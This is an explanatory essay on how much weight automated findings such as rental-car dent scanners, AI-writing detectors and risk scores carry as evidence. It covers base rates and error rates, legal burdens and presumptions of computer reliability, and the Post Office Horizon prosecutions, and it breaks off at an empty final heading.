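# How much weight AI-generated findings carry as evidence in consumer and legal disputes

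## How an automated finding becomes evidence in a dispute

An automated finding is a statement of fact about a person or thing that a machine produces and someone relies on. For example, a scanner at a rental lot may report new damage on a car, a program may report that a language model wrote a student's essay, or a bank's software may rate a payment as probable fraud. People can lose money, a degree or an account because of these findings, and some of them are wrong. When the person affected objects, someone, more often a complaints clerk than a judge, has to decide how much the machine's output proves.

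Courts have long tested human witnesses through methods such as the oath and cross-examination, but they have fewer ways to test machines. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Roth argues that some machine output is in effect a claim, and that the credibility of its source needs testing much as a witness's does. Mistakes can enter when people design the system, feed it data or operate it, and they are harder to spot when the system is opaque.

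### One dent, from camera to decision

Take an invented case. A renter collects a grey hatchback on Friday and returns it on Monday. On Tuesday the company emails a bill for $480: $300 to repair a dent in the left rear door, $115 for administration and $65 for a day off the road. The renter never saw a dent. (Real bills of this sort, from Hertz's scanners, drew questions from Senator Blumenthal's office (2025).)

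Vision Systems Design's *From Clipboards to Cameras* (2025) describes a commercial system in which a car rolls slowly past more than 20 cameras under flash lighting, and the images go to cloud servers for analysis. These photographs are the system's raw input, the data it receives before any processing. They are the most useful material in a dispute because anyone can look at them and form a view. They also take up the most storage, so a company that wants to save space has reason to keep the picture of a door the system flagged and delete the rest, including frames from a slightly different angle that would help tell a dent from a reflection.

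The model may analyse a resized copy of the photograph instead of the original. Baig, Kamal and Ullah (2025), in *Small Dents, Big Impact*, resized phone pictures to 640 by 640 pixels, without keeping their proportions, before training a dent detector on them. Suppose the photograph of the hatchback is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and covers an area of bodywork two metres wide and one and a half metres high. A round dent two centimetres across fills about 40 pixels each way. After the same resizing, it is about six pixels wide and nearly nine high. The finding rests on that small copy, which the software no longer needs once the model has run.

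The model then returns boxes around suspect areas, each with a score, in this case between 0 and 1. The left rear door gets 0.78. A lamp's reflection on the front wing might get 0.55 and an old scuff 0.40. The software reports any box that scores above a set threshold and ordinarily discards the rest. With the threshold at 0.70, it reports only the door. The discarded boxes would have shown whether the model was also reacting to reflections elsewhere on the car that day.

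Someone chose the 0.70 threshold, and if the rental company had set it at 0.80, the renter would have received no bill. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar choice in an unrelated field, software that classifies images of possible parking spaces. A detection rated 78% "parking" gets its final label automatically if the threshold is below 78%, and otherwise goes to a test engineer. The standard setting is 70%, and engineers can change it for "higher accuracy or shorter analysis time". A score of 0.78 does not mean a 78% chance that the renter dented the car, because that chance also depends on how often the system errs and how common new dents are.

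The software identifies the dent as new by comparing Monday's images with Friday's, so if Friday's scan missed an existing dent, the software would report it as new damage. This could realistically happen, since Baig and colleagues list reflections and sensitivity to lighting among their model's main drawbacks. The renter therefore needs full-size images from Friday as much as from Monday, but a bill may include Friday's images only as a thumbnail or not at all.

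A report then appears on a staff dashboard. According to Vision Systems Design, the commercial system attaches condition reports, scan images and timestamps to each vehicle. That list includes no score, threshold or software version. The vendor may well store these, but a customer who receives the ordinary report would not see them. In the invented case, an employee glances at the screen and clicks "confirm". The system records the approval, but probably not which images the employee opened or how many other findings they rejected that week.

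Brandes (2026) describes this gap in general terms in *Record Sufficiency*. Organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step between them, such as which rule someone applied and with what limits. Brandes observes this pattern but does not measure it across organisations. As a result, Brandes says, later readers take a status word to mean more than it did, so that "accepted" becomes "true". In the hatchback case, "0.78, left rear door" becomes "dent", then "new damage", and then "damage you caused" in the email to the renter, although no camera recorded the cause.

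The company then bills the renter for the damage. A renter who objects adds their own account and possibly a timestamped phone photo from Friday. Meanwhile, the company may repair the door or rent the hatchback to the next customer, after which nobody can examine the dent. Whoever decides the dispute is likely to have an invoice, a cropped image or two, the rental contract and the renter's word.

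### Inspection, detection and scoring

The hatchback scanner is an inspection system, which produces findings about the condition of a thing. A detection system produces findings that an event or act occurred, for example that a student handed in an essay written by a chatbot. A scoring system predicts something about a person or rates them, for example by estimating the risk that a borrower will default. These categories depend on the finding a system produces rather than how it works, because all three kinds compute scores internally. The scanner used its score of 0.78 to reach the finding "dent", whereas in a credit decision the score is itself the finding. Roth instead sorts machine evidence by type of machine, from camera images and basic instruments to complex algorithms.

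The kinds differ in how someone could prove a finding wrong. A mechanic can check for the dent by running a hand over the door, if the company has not yet repaired it. A past event is harder to check. *AI Based Evidence in Criminal Trials* describes systems that monitor a driver's steering, eyelid movements and lane departures, and record an alert when the readings reach a drowsiness threshold set by a programmer. Nobody can go back and examine the driver, but the driver was either drowsy or not, and a passenger's account or a video could help show which.

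A score about a person is much harder to check. Suppose the rental company's software gives the renter an 80% risk of keeping the car past the due date, and the renter returns it on time. That doesn't prove the score wrong, because one in five renters with that score should return the car on time. If the company refuses the rental because of the score, there is no outcome to compare it with.

There may be no correct number to compare it with. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid surveyed several accounts of what one person's "risk" could mean and found each at least somewhat unsatisfactory. Part of the trouble is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and each group has its own rate. The renter might be a first-time customer, a homeowner and a driver with two speeding tickets. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports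 that valid methods can give very different risks for the same patient. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) adds that even if nature did assign every individual an exact probability, nobody could hope to recover it.

The renter can still challenge a score by showing that the software used somebody else's late returns. The renter can also ask how past scores compared with what happened, and if they were out of line with reality, Dawid thinks people have every right to discount the next one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise argues that evaluation should focus on policies more than single actions, but it accepts that good calibration in the past (about 80% of the cases scored at 80% came true) gives some reason to trust a single prediction. Two models can be equally consistent with the data and still disagree about a person. *Reconciling Individual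 Probability Forecasts* (2022) offers a method that leaves few such people, and suggests that a decision-maker could use whichever prediction favours the person in those cases.

A challenge based on past scores requires records about many other people, which the company holds. While a renter contesting a dent needs good pictures of one door, one contesting a score may need a validation study, which tests the system on cases whose true answers are known.

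### Five legal terms

Lawyers would break the hatchback dispute down with five terms.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the dent |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The duty to prove a disputed fact, and to lose on that fact if the proof fails | The company wants the money, so it ordinarily has to prove that the dent appeared between Friday and Monday. |
| Standard of proof | How sure the decision-maker must be | In a civil court the judge must think it more likely than not that the dent appeared during the rental. |
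| Admissibility | Whether a decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all | A trial judge might refuse to look at the scanner report if no one can explain how the system produced it. |
| Weight | How far admitted evidence moves the decision | A judge who does look at the report may give it little weight because Friday's images are too dark to show the door. |
| Disclosure | The duty to show the other side relevant material; American courts call it discovery | The company would have to hand over Friday's full set of images, including any that help the renter. |

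Evidence can establish one fact in a dispute without establishing another. New York City's small-claims statute, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Informal and simplified procedure on small claims*, treats a paid repair bill or two itemized estimates as prima facie evidence of a repair's reasonable cost and necessity, which is enough to establish both unless the other side rebuts it. The company can therefore prove its $300 with two estimates from body shops, but they don't show when the dent appeared.

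### Where people decide such disputes

The rules of evidence are the body of law that governs admissibility. How strictly they apply depends on where the renter takes the complaint.

- Company complaint desk: no rules of evidence. An employee of one of the parties looks at whatever is in the file.
- Card issuer: the renter can ask the bank to reverse the charge. Bank staff compare documents from both sides under the card network's own rules, and nobody testifies.
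- Ombudsman: an independent complaints body, with loose rules. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints about financial firms, so it could look at how the card issuer treated the renter. The FCA Handbook, the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority, lets the ombudsman consider evidence that a court would exclude, and exclude evidence that a court would admit. Under the same Handbook rule the ombudsman may also take account of a party's failure to provide information.
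- Arbitrator: a private decision-maker whom the parties' contract provides for. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is the predominant provider in American consumer disputes, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Using the AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*. The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2025) make it unnecessary to follow the legal rules of evidence.
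- Regulator: usually looks for a pattern across many customers and seldom rules on one bill. Investigators can gather material informally, but they have to satisfy a court's rules if they sue.
- Small-claims court: a real judge, or in New York sometimes an arbitrator, with relaxed rules. The New York statute frees the court from nearly all rules of evidence, privilege being the main exception. In England and Wales, under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, hearings are informal and "the strict rules of evidence do not apply".
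- Full trial: the rules apply in full. The company may have to show that the report is authentic and the method reliable, and the renter's lawyer can cross-examine its witnesses.

A $480 bill will almost never get to the end of that list, because a lawyer would cost more than the bill. Informal procedures also cover much larger claims. The limit for English small claims is normally £10,000, and the American Arbitration Association decides disputes of up to $25,000 on documents alone unless the parties agree or the arbitrator decides otherwise. People without lawyers who have modest financial claims are by far the largest group of court users, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales (2021), and small-claims courts relax the rules for them. So unless the customer simply pays, most consumer disputes end in a forum that does not apply the formal rules of evidence.

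Informal hearings may become rarer in England. Currently, a judge can decide a small claim on paper only if all parties agree. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Part 27* (2026) proposed letting judges do so without that agreement, after a pilot in five court centres from June 2022 to October 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *CPR Committee consults on allowing judges to decide small claims* describes the pilot. The draft leaves the evidence rule unchanged.

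In these places the scanner report is admitted almost automatically, and the parties argue about how much weight it deserves. To make that argument the renter needs Friday's images, which the relaxed procedure makes harder to get. New York's small-claims court allows disclosure only by court order. The English rules remove the ordinary disclosure duties and have each side serve the documents it intends to rely on, so the company can serve Monday's close-up and leave out Friday's images. An expert needs the court's permission to give evidence, and the winning side can recover at most £750 of the expert's fee. The judge can order the company to provide further information, and an arbitrator under the AAA rules can order it to produce relevant documents, but a renter who has never heard of thresholds or discarded frames may not know to ask.

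## What an error rate says about a single case

Suppose the maker of the scanner in the hatchback case advertises that it wrongly flags only 1% of undamaged cars. The chance that the company is right about the renter's door also depends on what share of its cars come back with new damage, which the maker can't know. That chance might be 66% or 32%, though a claims handler could easily read the advertised rate as meaning 99%.

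### From error rates to a probability

The maker's 1% is a false positive rate, the share of undamaged cars that the system flags. Sensitivity is the share of damaged cars that it flags. The base rate is the share of returned cars that have new damage. Together these three numbers give the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged car has new damage.

Say 100,000 cars come back in a year and 2% of them have new damage. The scanner flags 95% of those cars and 1% of the rest.

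| | New damage | No new damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,880 flags, 1,900 are right, or about 66%. If "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%, a flag alone is enough to show new damage. Now suppose only 0.5% of cars come back with new damage. The scanner correctly flags 475 of the 500 damaged cars and wrongly flags 995 of the 99,500 undamaged ones, so about 32% of flags are right. The scanner's error rates are the same as before, but a flag alone no longer meets the standard. The base rate has to be at least just over 1% for a flag alone to meet it.

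A company may not know its own base rate. If it counts every flag as damage, it will record a rate of 2.9% in the first case and 1.5% in the second, and the second figure is nearly three times the true rate. To get a more accurate rate, somebody has to check a sample of cars by hand.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers in a form that makes it easier to add other evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

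A base rate of 2% gives prior odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a flag is if the car has new damage than if it does not. Here it is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 95 to 49, which is a probability of 95 out of 144, or 66% again.

Suppose an employee also walked round the hatchback on Monday and noted no damage. If employees miss one new dent in five and never report one that isn't there, that note is a fifth as likely if the car had a new dent as if it didn't. The odds of a new dent fall to 19 to 49, a probability of 28%, assuming the employee's misses are unrelated to the scanner's mistakes. So even a human check that misses a fifth of new dents can make the scanner's finding more likely wrong than right.

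### The prosecutor's fallacy and its relatives

The claims handler who turned a 1% false positive rate into 99% certainty committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The handler confused the probability that an undamaged car is flagged (1%) with the probability that a flagged car is undamaged (34% in the first example).

In an extreme case from *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986), a witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder, and an expert testifies that one man in ten million fits that description. The defendant, Mullins, fits it. Among a billion men, about a hundred would fit, so on this evidence alone the probability that Mullins did it is one in a hundred.

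Some people make a similar mistake with the likelihood ratio and say that a flagged car is 95 times more likely to have new damage than not. Kaye and Stern (2025) warn against this in the *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American federal judges. In their example, blood at a crime scene is type A, like the defendant's. Since 42% of people have type A blood, the match is about 2.3 times more probable if the blood is the defendant's than if it came from a random person. If the other evidence put the odds that the blood is the defendant's at 1 to 10, the match raises the probability only to about 19%.

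Vendors often prefer to quote "accuracy", the share of all cases that the system gets right. The scanner in the table is 98.9% accurate, but a broken scanner that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Kaye and Stern describe a home pregnancy test whose manufacturer advertised it as 99.5% accurate. The test had made one mistake in 200 uses, but only two of the women tested were not pregnant, so the company had learned almost nothing about false positives.

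### One flag among many

Even a correct flag does not show who caused the damage. An attendant may have scraped the hatchback while parking it, before Friday's handover or after Monday's return. Suppose three-quarters of new dents happen while the renter has the car. The probability that the scanner is right and the dent happened during the rental is then 66% times 75%, or just under 50%. The company would have met a more-likely-than-not standard at 66%, but it narrowly misses it at this lower figure.

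The 66% is also an average over all flags, strong and weak. In the hatchback case, the threshold was 0.70 and the door scored 0.78. Suppose that raising the threshold to 0.80 would cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2% and the sensitivity from 95% to 80%. The company would then make 1,600 correct flags and 196 false ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 400 damaged cars instead of 100. The lower threshold adds 300 correct flags and 784 false ones, so only 28% of the extra cars it flags have new damage. The hatchback is one of those cars. A renter who learns the score and the threshold can make this argument if the company has results broken down by score.

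Weather can matter as much. Suppose one car in ten comes back wet or dirty, and the false positive rate is 5.5% for those cars and 0.5% for the rest. The overall rate is still 1%. If 2% of cars in each group are damaged, a flag is right about 79% of the time on a clean, dry car and about 26% of the time on a wet or dirty one. These numbers are invented, but any average over mixed cases can mislead in the same way. Kaye and Stern give the example of a university that admits 44% of male applicants and 33% of female applicants, although each of its two colleges admits men and women at the same rate. The overall rates differ because most of the women applied to the college with the lower admission rate.

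A company might answer these doubts by running a second, different detector, since rerunning the first on the same photograph would add no evidence. If the two made mistakes independently, the second would repeat only about 10 of the first one's 980 false flags, and a car that both flagged would have new damage more than 99% of the time. But two models that learned from similar pictures may both mistake a lamp's reflection for a dent. If the second repeats 80% of the false flags and 97% of the correct ones, a flag from both raises the probability of new damage only from 66% to 70%.

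In *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case, prosecutors multiplied the frequencies of several features of a couple and got a probability of one in twelve million. Kaye and Stern cite the case as a famous example of multiplying frequencies without apparent attention to whether the features were related. Two of the features, a beard and a moustache, tend to occur together.

### How little a small test proves

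These calculations treated the error rates as known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from a test, and a small test can make a scanner look more accurate than it is. Suppose the scanner's maker tests it on 300 undamaged cars and gets no false alarms. If the scanner's actual false positive rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the test cannot confidently rule out a rate of 1%, the rate that produced 980 wrong flags in the example.

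When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and gave it for samples of more than 30. To support a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the scanner's maker would need to scan about 3,000 undamaged cars without a false alarm. They would have to be different cars, because ten photographs of one door are closer to one trial than to ten.

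The upper limit is also easy to misread as a best estimate, or as meaning that there is a 5% chance the true rate is above 1%. Winkler and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits may backfire when people use them in further calculations. At a 2% base rate, a flag would be right 95% of the time if the scanner's actual false positive rate were 0.1%, but 66% of the time if it were 1%. Winkler and colleagues prefer to use all the available information and carry the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. That seems right for a dispute too, because 300 tests with no false positives leave the decision-maker with a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

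### What a sound validation study needs

People are bad at guessing error rates, which is one reason to insist on measuring them. A 2016 report on forensic science in American criminal courts by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described an experiment in which mock jurors thought a qualified examiner would wrongly match two fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons. The FBI's studies pointed to a rate of about one in several hundred.

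PCAST concluded that a method is valid only if somebody has tested it empirically, under conditions appropriate to its intended use, and estimated how often it is wrong. For methods that rest on an examiner's judgement, it called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners decide many cases and the researchers count the errors. The US Department of Justice rejected the claim that only such studies can establish validity, and declined to follow PCAST's recommendations. Whether or not the Department is right about human examiners, its argument does little to help the seller of an image model, who usually can't work out the error rate from the design and so has to measure it.

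The testers first need to know the right answers. For a dent scanner, mechanics could examine a sample of cars by hand before and after rental, without seeing the scanner's results. The sample would have to include cars that the scanner passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal how many dents it missed. It should also include borderline cases. Kaye and Stern describe a machine-learning study of autism diagnosis that left such cases out, and accuracy fell when a later dataset included them. Testing a dent scanner on deep dents and spotless doors, but not on scuffs and hail marks, would be equivalent.

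The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the tool will be used. A scanner that will operate at an airport lot needs testing there, in rain and at night, with cars as dirty as customers leave them. Otherwise it may pass the test for the wrong reason. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans using a dataset whose healthy examples were children, and the models relied on features that identified children. Similarly, if a vendor photographed its dented cars in a body shop and its undamaged ones in a showroom, a model could classify every car correctly by recognising the showroom.

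A test result applies to the software version and threshold that the testers used. An update can change both error rates, so a good test of last year's software may provide little evidence about the flag in dispute. Kaye and Stern add that even after a system passes a test on data from a new source, its users need to keep checking that the relationships in the data have not changed.

Finally, the testers should be independent of the seller, because scoring a test involves choices. In a small experiment that Kaye and Stern describe, firearms examiners compared cartridge cases and made no mistakes in the 75 comparisons where they reached a conclusion. They called another 157 pairs inconclusive, all from different guns. Their record was either 100% or 32% correct, depending on whether the inconclusive results count against them, and experts still disagree about that. A scanner that returns "unclear,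 send to staff" raises the same problem. Independent testers can settle the scoring rule before they see any results.

Anyone who presents an AI finding as evidence should report the tool's sensitivity as well as its false positive rate. PCAST wanted firearms examiners who testify to report the error rate from the one suitable study, 1 in 66 with an upper limit of 1 in 46. In a commentary on PCAST's report, Kaye asked whether a false positive rate alone conveys how much a positive finding proves. It doesn't, because that also depends on sensitivity. A scanner with a false positive rate of 1% that catches only 20% of dents has a likelihood ratio of 20, and at a 2% base rate its flags are right 29% of the time. How low an error rate must be is a separate question, and PCAST accepted in an addendum to its report that the answer depends on context.

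### Can bare statistics ever be enough?

So far, a probability above 50% has counted as proof. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it should, mostly using invented cases. In the philosopher L. J. Cohen's gatecrasher case, from 1977, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets or witnesses. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen arbitrarily, and prove a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay. Cohen thought it plainly unjust for him to lose. The organisers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect a thousand entrance fees, 499 of them from people who had already paid. Cohen concluded that courts do not use ordinary mathematical probability.

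*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version of the blue bus case. A bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable identifies it as one of the Blue Bus Company's. Courts readily accept this kind of evidence. If there is no witness but the company runs 70% of the buses in town, most people feel that it should not have to pay, although the probability that its bus caused the harm seems to be the same.

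Defenders of statistics reply that this feeling is mistaken. A court that follows the 70% figure will be wrong in 30% of such cases, while a court that always finds for the company will be wrong in 70%. They add that all evidence is statistical, because the only reason to believe an eyewitness is that such witnesses are usually right. Eyewitnesses can also be less reliable than a good statistic, so a rule that always preferred them would produce more wrong verdicts.

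Thomson accepts most of that but thinks something is missing. In her version, six of every ten cabs in town are red and belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. The market share has no such causal link to the accident. Thomson compares a jury that relies on market share to a man who knows that his friend holds five of a hundred lottery tickets. He can be 95% sure that the friend will lose, but he doesn't *know* it, and if he turns out to be right, it is by luck. To the objection that all evidence is statistical, Thomson replies that we use witnesses' error rates to judge how far to trust a causal link, and that we still need the link.

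Enoch and colleagues describe the difference in terms of "sensitivity". A belief is sensitive, in their sense, if the person would not have held it had it been false. This is unrelated to a scanner's sensitivity, which is the share of dents it catches. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have said so, but the company would still have run 70% of the buses. Enoch and colleagues doubt that courts should care about this difference for its own sake. A later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, discusses this worry as "knowledge-fetishism". It would be hard to explain to an injured person why the court accepted more wrong verdicts so that its right ones would count as knowledge.

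In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher (2015) develop an incentive argument for a legal audience. If a spectator will be held liable for gatecrashing whether or not he pays, he has little reason to pay. Evidence that depends on what people do gives them a reason to behave well. This seems the strongest ground for resisting bare statistics in consumer disputes, because it doesn't require anyone to settle what knowledge is. A rental company that billed customers according to the average damage in their age group would give none of them a reason to drive carefully.

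Pardo, a legal scholar, holds that the important property of a belief is "safety", roughly whether it could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Allen and Pardo also argue that fact-finders compare competing explanations and need not attach numbers to them. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that their objections apply to particular ways of calculating, not to probabilistic reasoning itself. Courts have not been wholly consistent either. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan appeals court sided with a plaintiff whose evidence was that a yellow truck with a Hertz logo had caused the damage, and that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

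### Is a machine's flag bare statistics?

The scanner's flag on the hatchback looks much more like eyewitness evidence than market-share evidence. If there is a dent, it changed the light that reached the camera, and the resulting image led the model to flag the door. Without the dent, the scanner probably would not have flagged it. The scanner's error rate therefore matters the way a witness's eyesight does. Thomson says that the more often other colours look red to a witness, the less we should trust the witness's report of a red cab. The same reasoning applies to a scanner that often mistakes reflections for dents.

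But the flag is individual evidence only of what the scanner responded to. In Thomson's example, the victim swerved into a parked car because she saw a cab weaving towards her. What she saw is good individual evidence that the vehicle was a cab, but not that the cab was red. Similarly, the scan may be good evidence that this door has a dent without being evidence of who made it. If the company blames the renter because three-quarters of new dents happen during rentals, it is relying on a bare statistic for the part of the case that matters most to the renter.

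The 66% combines a likelihood ratio of 95, which comes from how the scanner responds to dents, with prior odds of 1 to 49, which come from how often other people's cars were damaged. At a branch where 60% of cars came back damaged, the company could show that damage was more than 50% likely without scanning the car, which would put it in the position of the rodeo organisers. Anyone uneasy about bare statistics therefore has reason to ask for the likelihood ratio and the base rate separately.

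Scores about people are often closer to the market share. If software rates a customer as a fraud risk because of age, address and a new account, those facts would be the same if the customer were honest. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) shows that such a profile can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In its example, where 1% of the population has a prior conviction, a prior conviction has a likelihood ratio of 74 for the claim that someone committed *some* burglary, but only 40 for the claim that they committed the one at issue. A score based on events surrounding the disputed payment, such as a login from an unfamiliar device minutes earlier, is better evidence about that payment.

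AI-writing detectors are harder to classify. How a student wrote an essay affects the text, and the text determines the score, so there is the kind of causal link Thomson requires. But if a student's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector would flag the student's honest work too. For that student, a flag reflects style and is little evidence of who wrote the essay, even if the detector's average false positive rate is very low.

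## Who has to prove that the machine was right

The burden of proof ordinarily falls on whoever asserts a fact, which in the hatchback dispute means the rental company. If the judge can't decide whether the dent is new, the renter wins without having to say anything about scanners at all. (If the company has already charged the renter's card, the renter may have to sue to get the money back, which muddies the question of who is asserting what.)

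Under a presumption of reliability, the court assumes the scanner worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it didn't. The company can simply submit its report, leaving the renter to look for signs of a malfunction. The most useful evidence would be the scanner's fault history, its other flags that day and complaints from other customers, but the company or its supplier holds all of these.

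How much the renter must produce depends on the kind of presumption. If it is only evidential, the renter has to raise a doubt, and the company must then prove that the scanner worked. If it reverses the legal burden, the renter has to prove that the scanner failed. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence about the English presumption, describes it both ways. In the foreword, the computer is presumed right "unless someone can show it is not", but in the main text the burden shifts back once someone shows that the software "may not have been functioning correctly". In response, the barrister Stephen Mason argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that casting some doubt should be enough, and that asking for more would put the burden of proof on the accused.

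Even a scanner that worked properly on Monday may have been wrong about the hatchback. An image model makes mistakes even when it runs as intended, and none of the 980 false flags in the earlier example required a fault in the cameras or the code. The presumption that a machine was in working order developed for simple instruments, which are nearly always about right when they work. A judge who applies it to a dent scanner should conclude only that the scanner's usual error rates apply. If a third of its flags are wrong at those rates, the company still needs to show that this one was right.

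### Section 69 and the rule that replaced it

From the mid-1980s until 2000, English criminal law required the party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the document was admissible as evidence of the facts stated in it only if that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document. A 1968 Act set comparable conditions for civil courts, and Parliament repealed them in 1995.

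Courts required little proof under section 69. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, without hearing from a computer expert. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), it allowed a breath-test result from a machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock did not affect the alcohol reading.

In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, proposed abolishing section 69. It thought the section missed the main causes of inaccuracy, because most computer errors were either obvious or came from what people had typed in. Networks were also making compliance harder, and someone who received a printout from another organisation's computer often could not vouch for that computer. The Commission also argued that the section was illogical, because it applied to a printout that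 a party put before the court but not to one that an expert had used to reach an opinion.

The Commission saw no need for a new statutory test because the common law already presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament repealed section 69 in a 1999 Act, and from 2000 the common-law presumption also covered computers. The Commission expected this to "work fairly", according to *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), from a British research project on AI in criminal justice. The Commission assumed that a defendant would need very little evidence to rebut the presumption, and that courts would not convict someone who had no means of challenging the system.

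Mason thinks the Commission was wrong to reason from basic breath-test devices when computer systems were already far more complex. The Commission's belief that computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone's typing mistake has held up least well.

### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of them, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash there should be. If the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and in many cases prosecuted them.

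Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), compared with 90 convictions in the 11 years before. The average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. This increase gave the Post Office good reason to ask whether subpostmasters had really become so much more dishonest, although it did not by itself prove that Horizon was wrong, because a better accounting system might also catch more thieves. An individual defendant saw only one branch's accounts and so could not make the comparison.

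Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, was sued over a shortfall of about £25,000 and could not afford a lawyer. The High Court held in 2007 that because he had signed off the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He lost, and a costs bill of £321,000 bankrupted him. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon's fault records before her trial for theft in 2010 and did not get what they needed. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

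Lawal and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say it was "precisely" the presumption of reliability that allowed such miscarriages of justice. The burden of proof moved onto Castleton because of the law on signed accounts. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, reports that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Mason argues that the prosecuting barrister did use it at Misra's trial, but he accepts that there is little case law in which a party has openly relied on it.

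Judges and juries may have believed that the computer was right whether or not a rule told them to presume it. Experience with Capture, an older Post Office program used in the 1990s, also suggests this. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for Capture's users, told the House of Lords that June Tooby, a postmistress, defended herself in court and explained why she thought the program was wrong, but the judge dismissed the idea out of hand (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Bill*). Section 69 was still in force for criminal cases when branches used Capture. In March 2026 the first appeal against a Capture conviction was heading to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

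### What *Bates v Post Office* found

The subpostmasters had little success until about 550 of them, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, after a trial about the software, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon system, in use until 2010, had not been "remotely robust". Its replacement was better, but it also had bugs that could cause discrepancies in branch accounts. Experts for both sides had agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs with lasting effects on those accounts.

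A fault that surfaced in 2015 shows how hard such bugs were for branch staff to spot. A worker at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to stick, the worker pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found similar duplicates going back five years.

The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the original system, some insertions could look as though the subpostmaster had made them. If a third party can edit the accounts, a shortfall is no longer clear evidence against the person at the till, even if the arithmetic is right.

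Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's incident tickets and its Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and how to work around them. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log, disputing its relevance and questioning whether it existed. Once the claimants' expert had the log, he could connect known faults to particular branches. The judge wrote that the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability "amounts to the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

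The presumption did not change between Misra's trial and this judgment. The claimants won because they got the records and could pay experts to read them. They had settled for £57.75 million before the ruling, and legal and funding costs took most of it. A person with one disputed shortfall, let alone a $480 bill, could not have brought such a case.

*Bates* also casts doubt on section 69 as a remedy. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu's witness statements still repeated section 69's wording, that the system was operating properly or that any fault had not affected the data. Misra's prosecutors had a statement of this kind in 2010, and a Fujitsu witness gave another in *Bates*. A supplier that routinely signs such statements would probably have signed them under section 69 as well.

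In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect sought to reverse the burden of proof by treating the shortfalls as certain losses. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions from the period in bulk.

### The Ministry of Justice review

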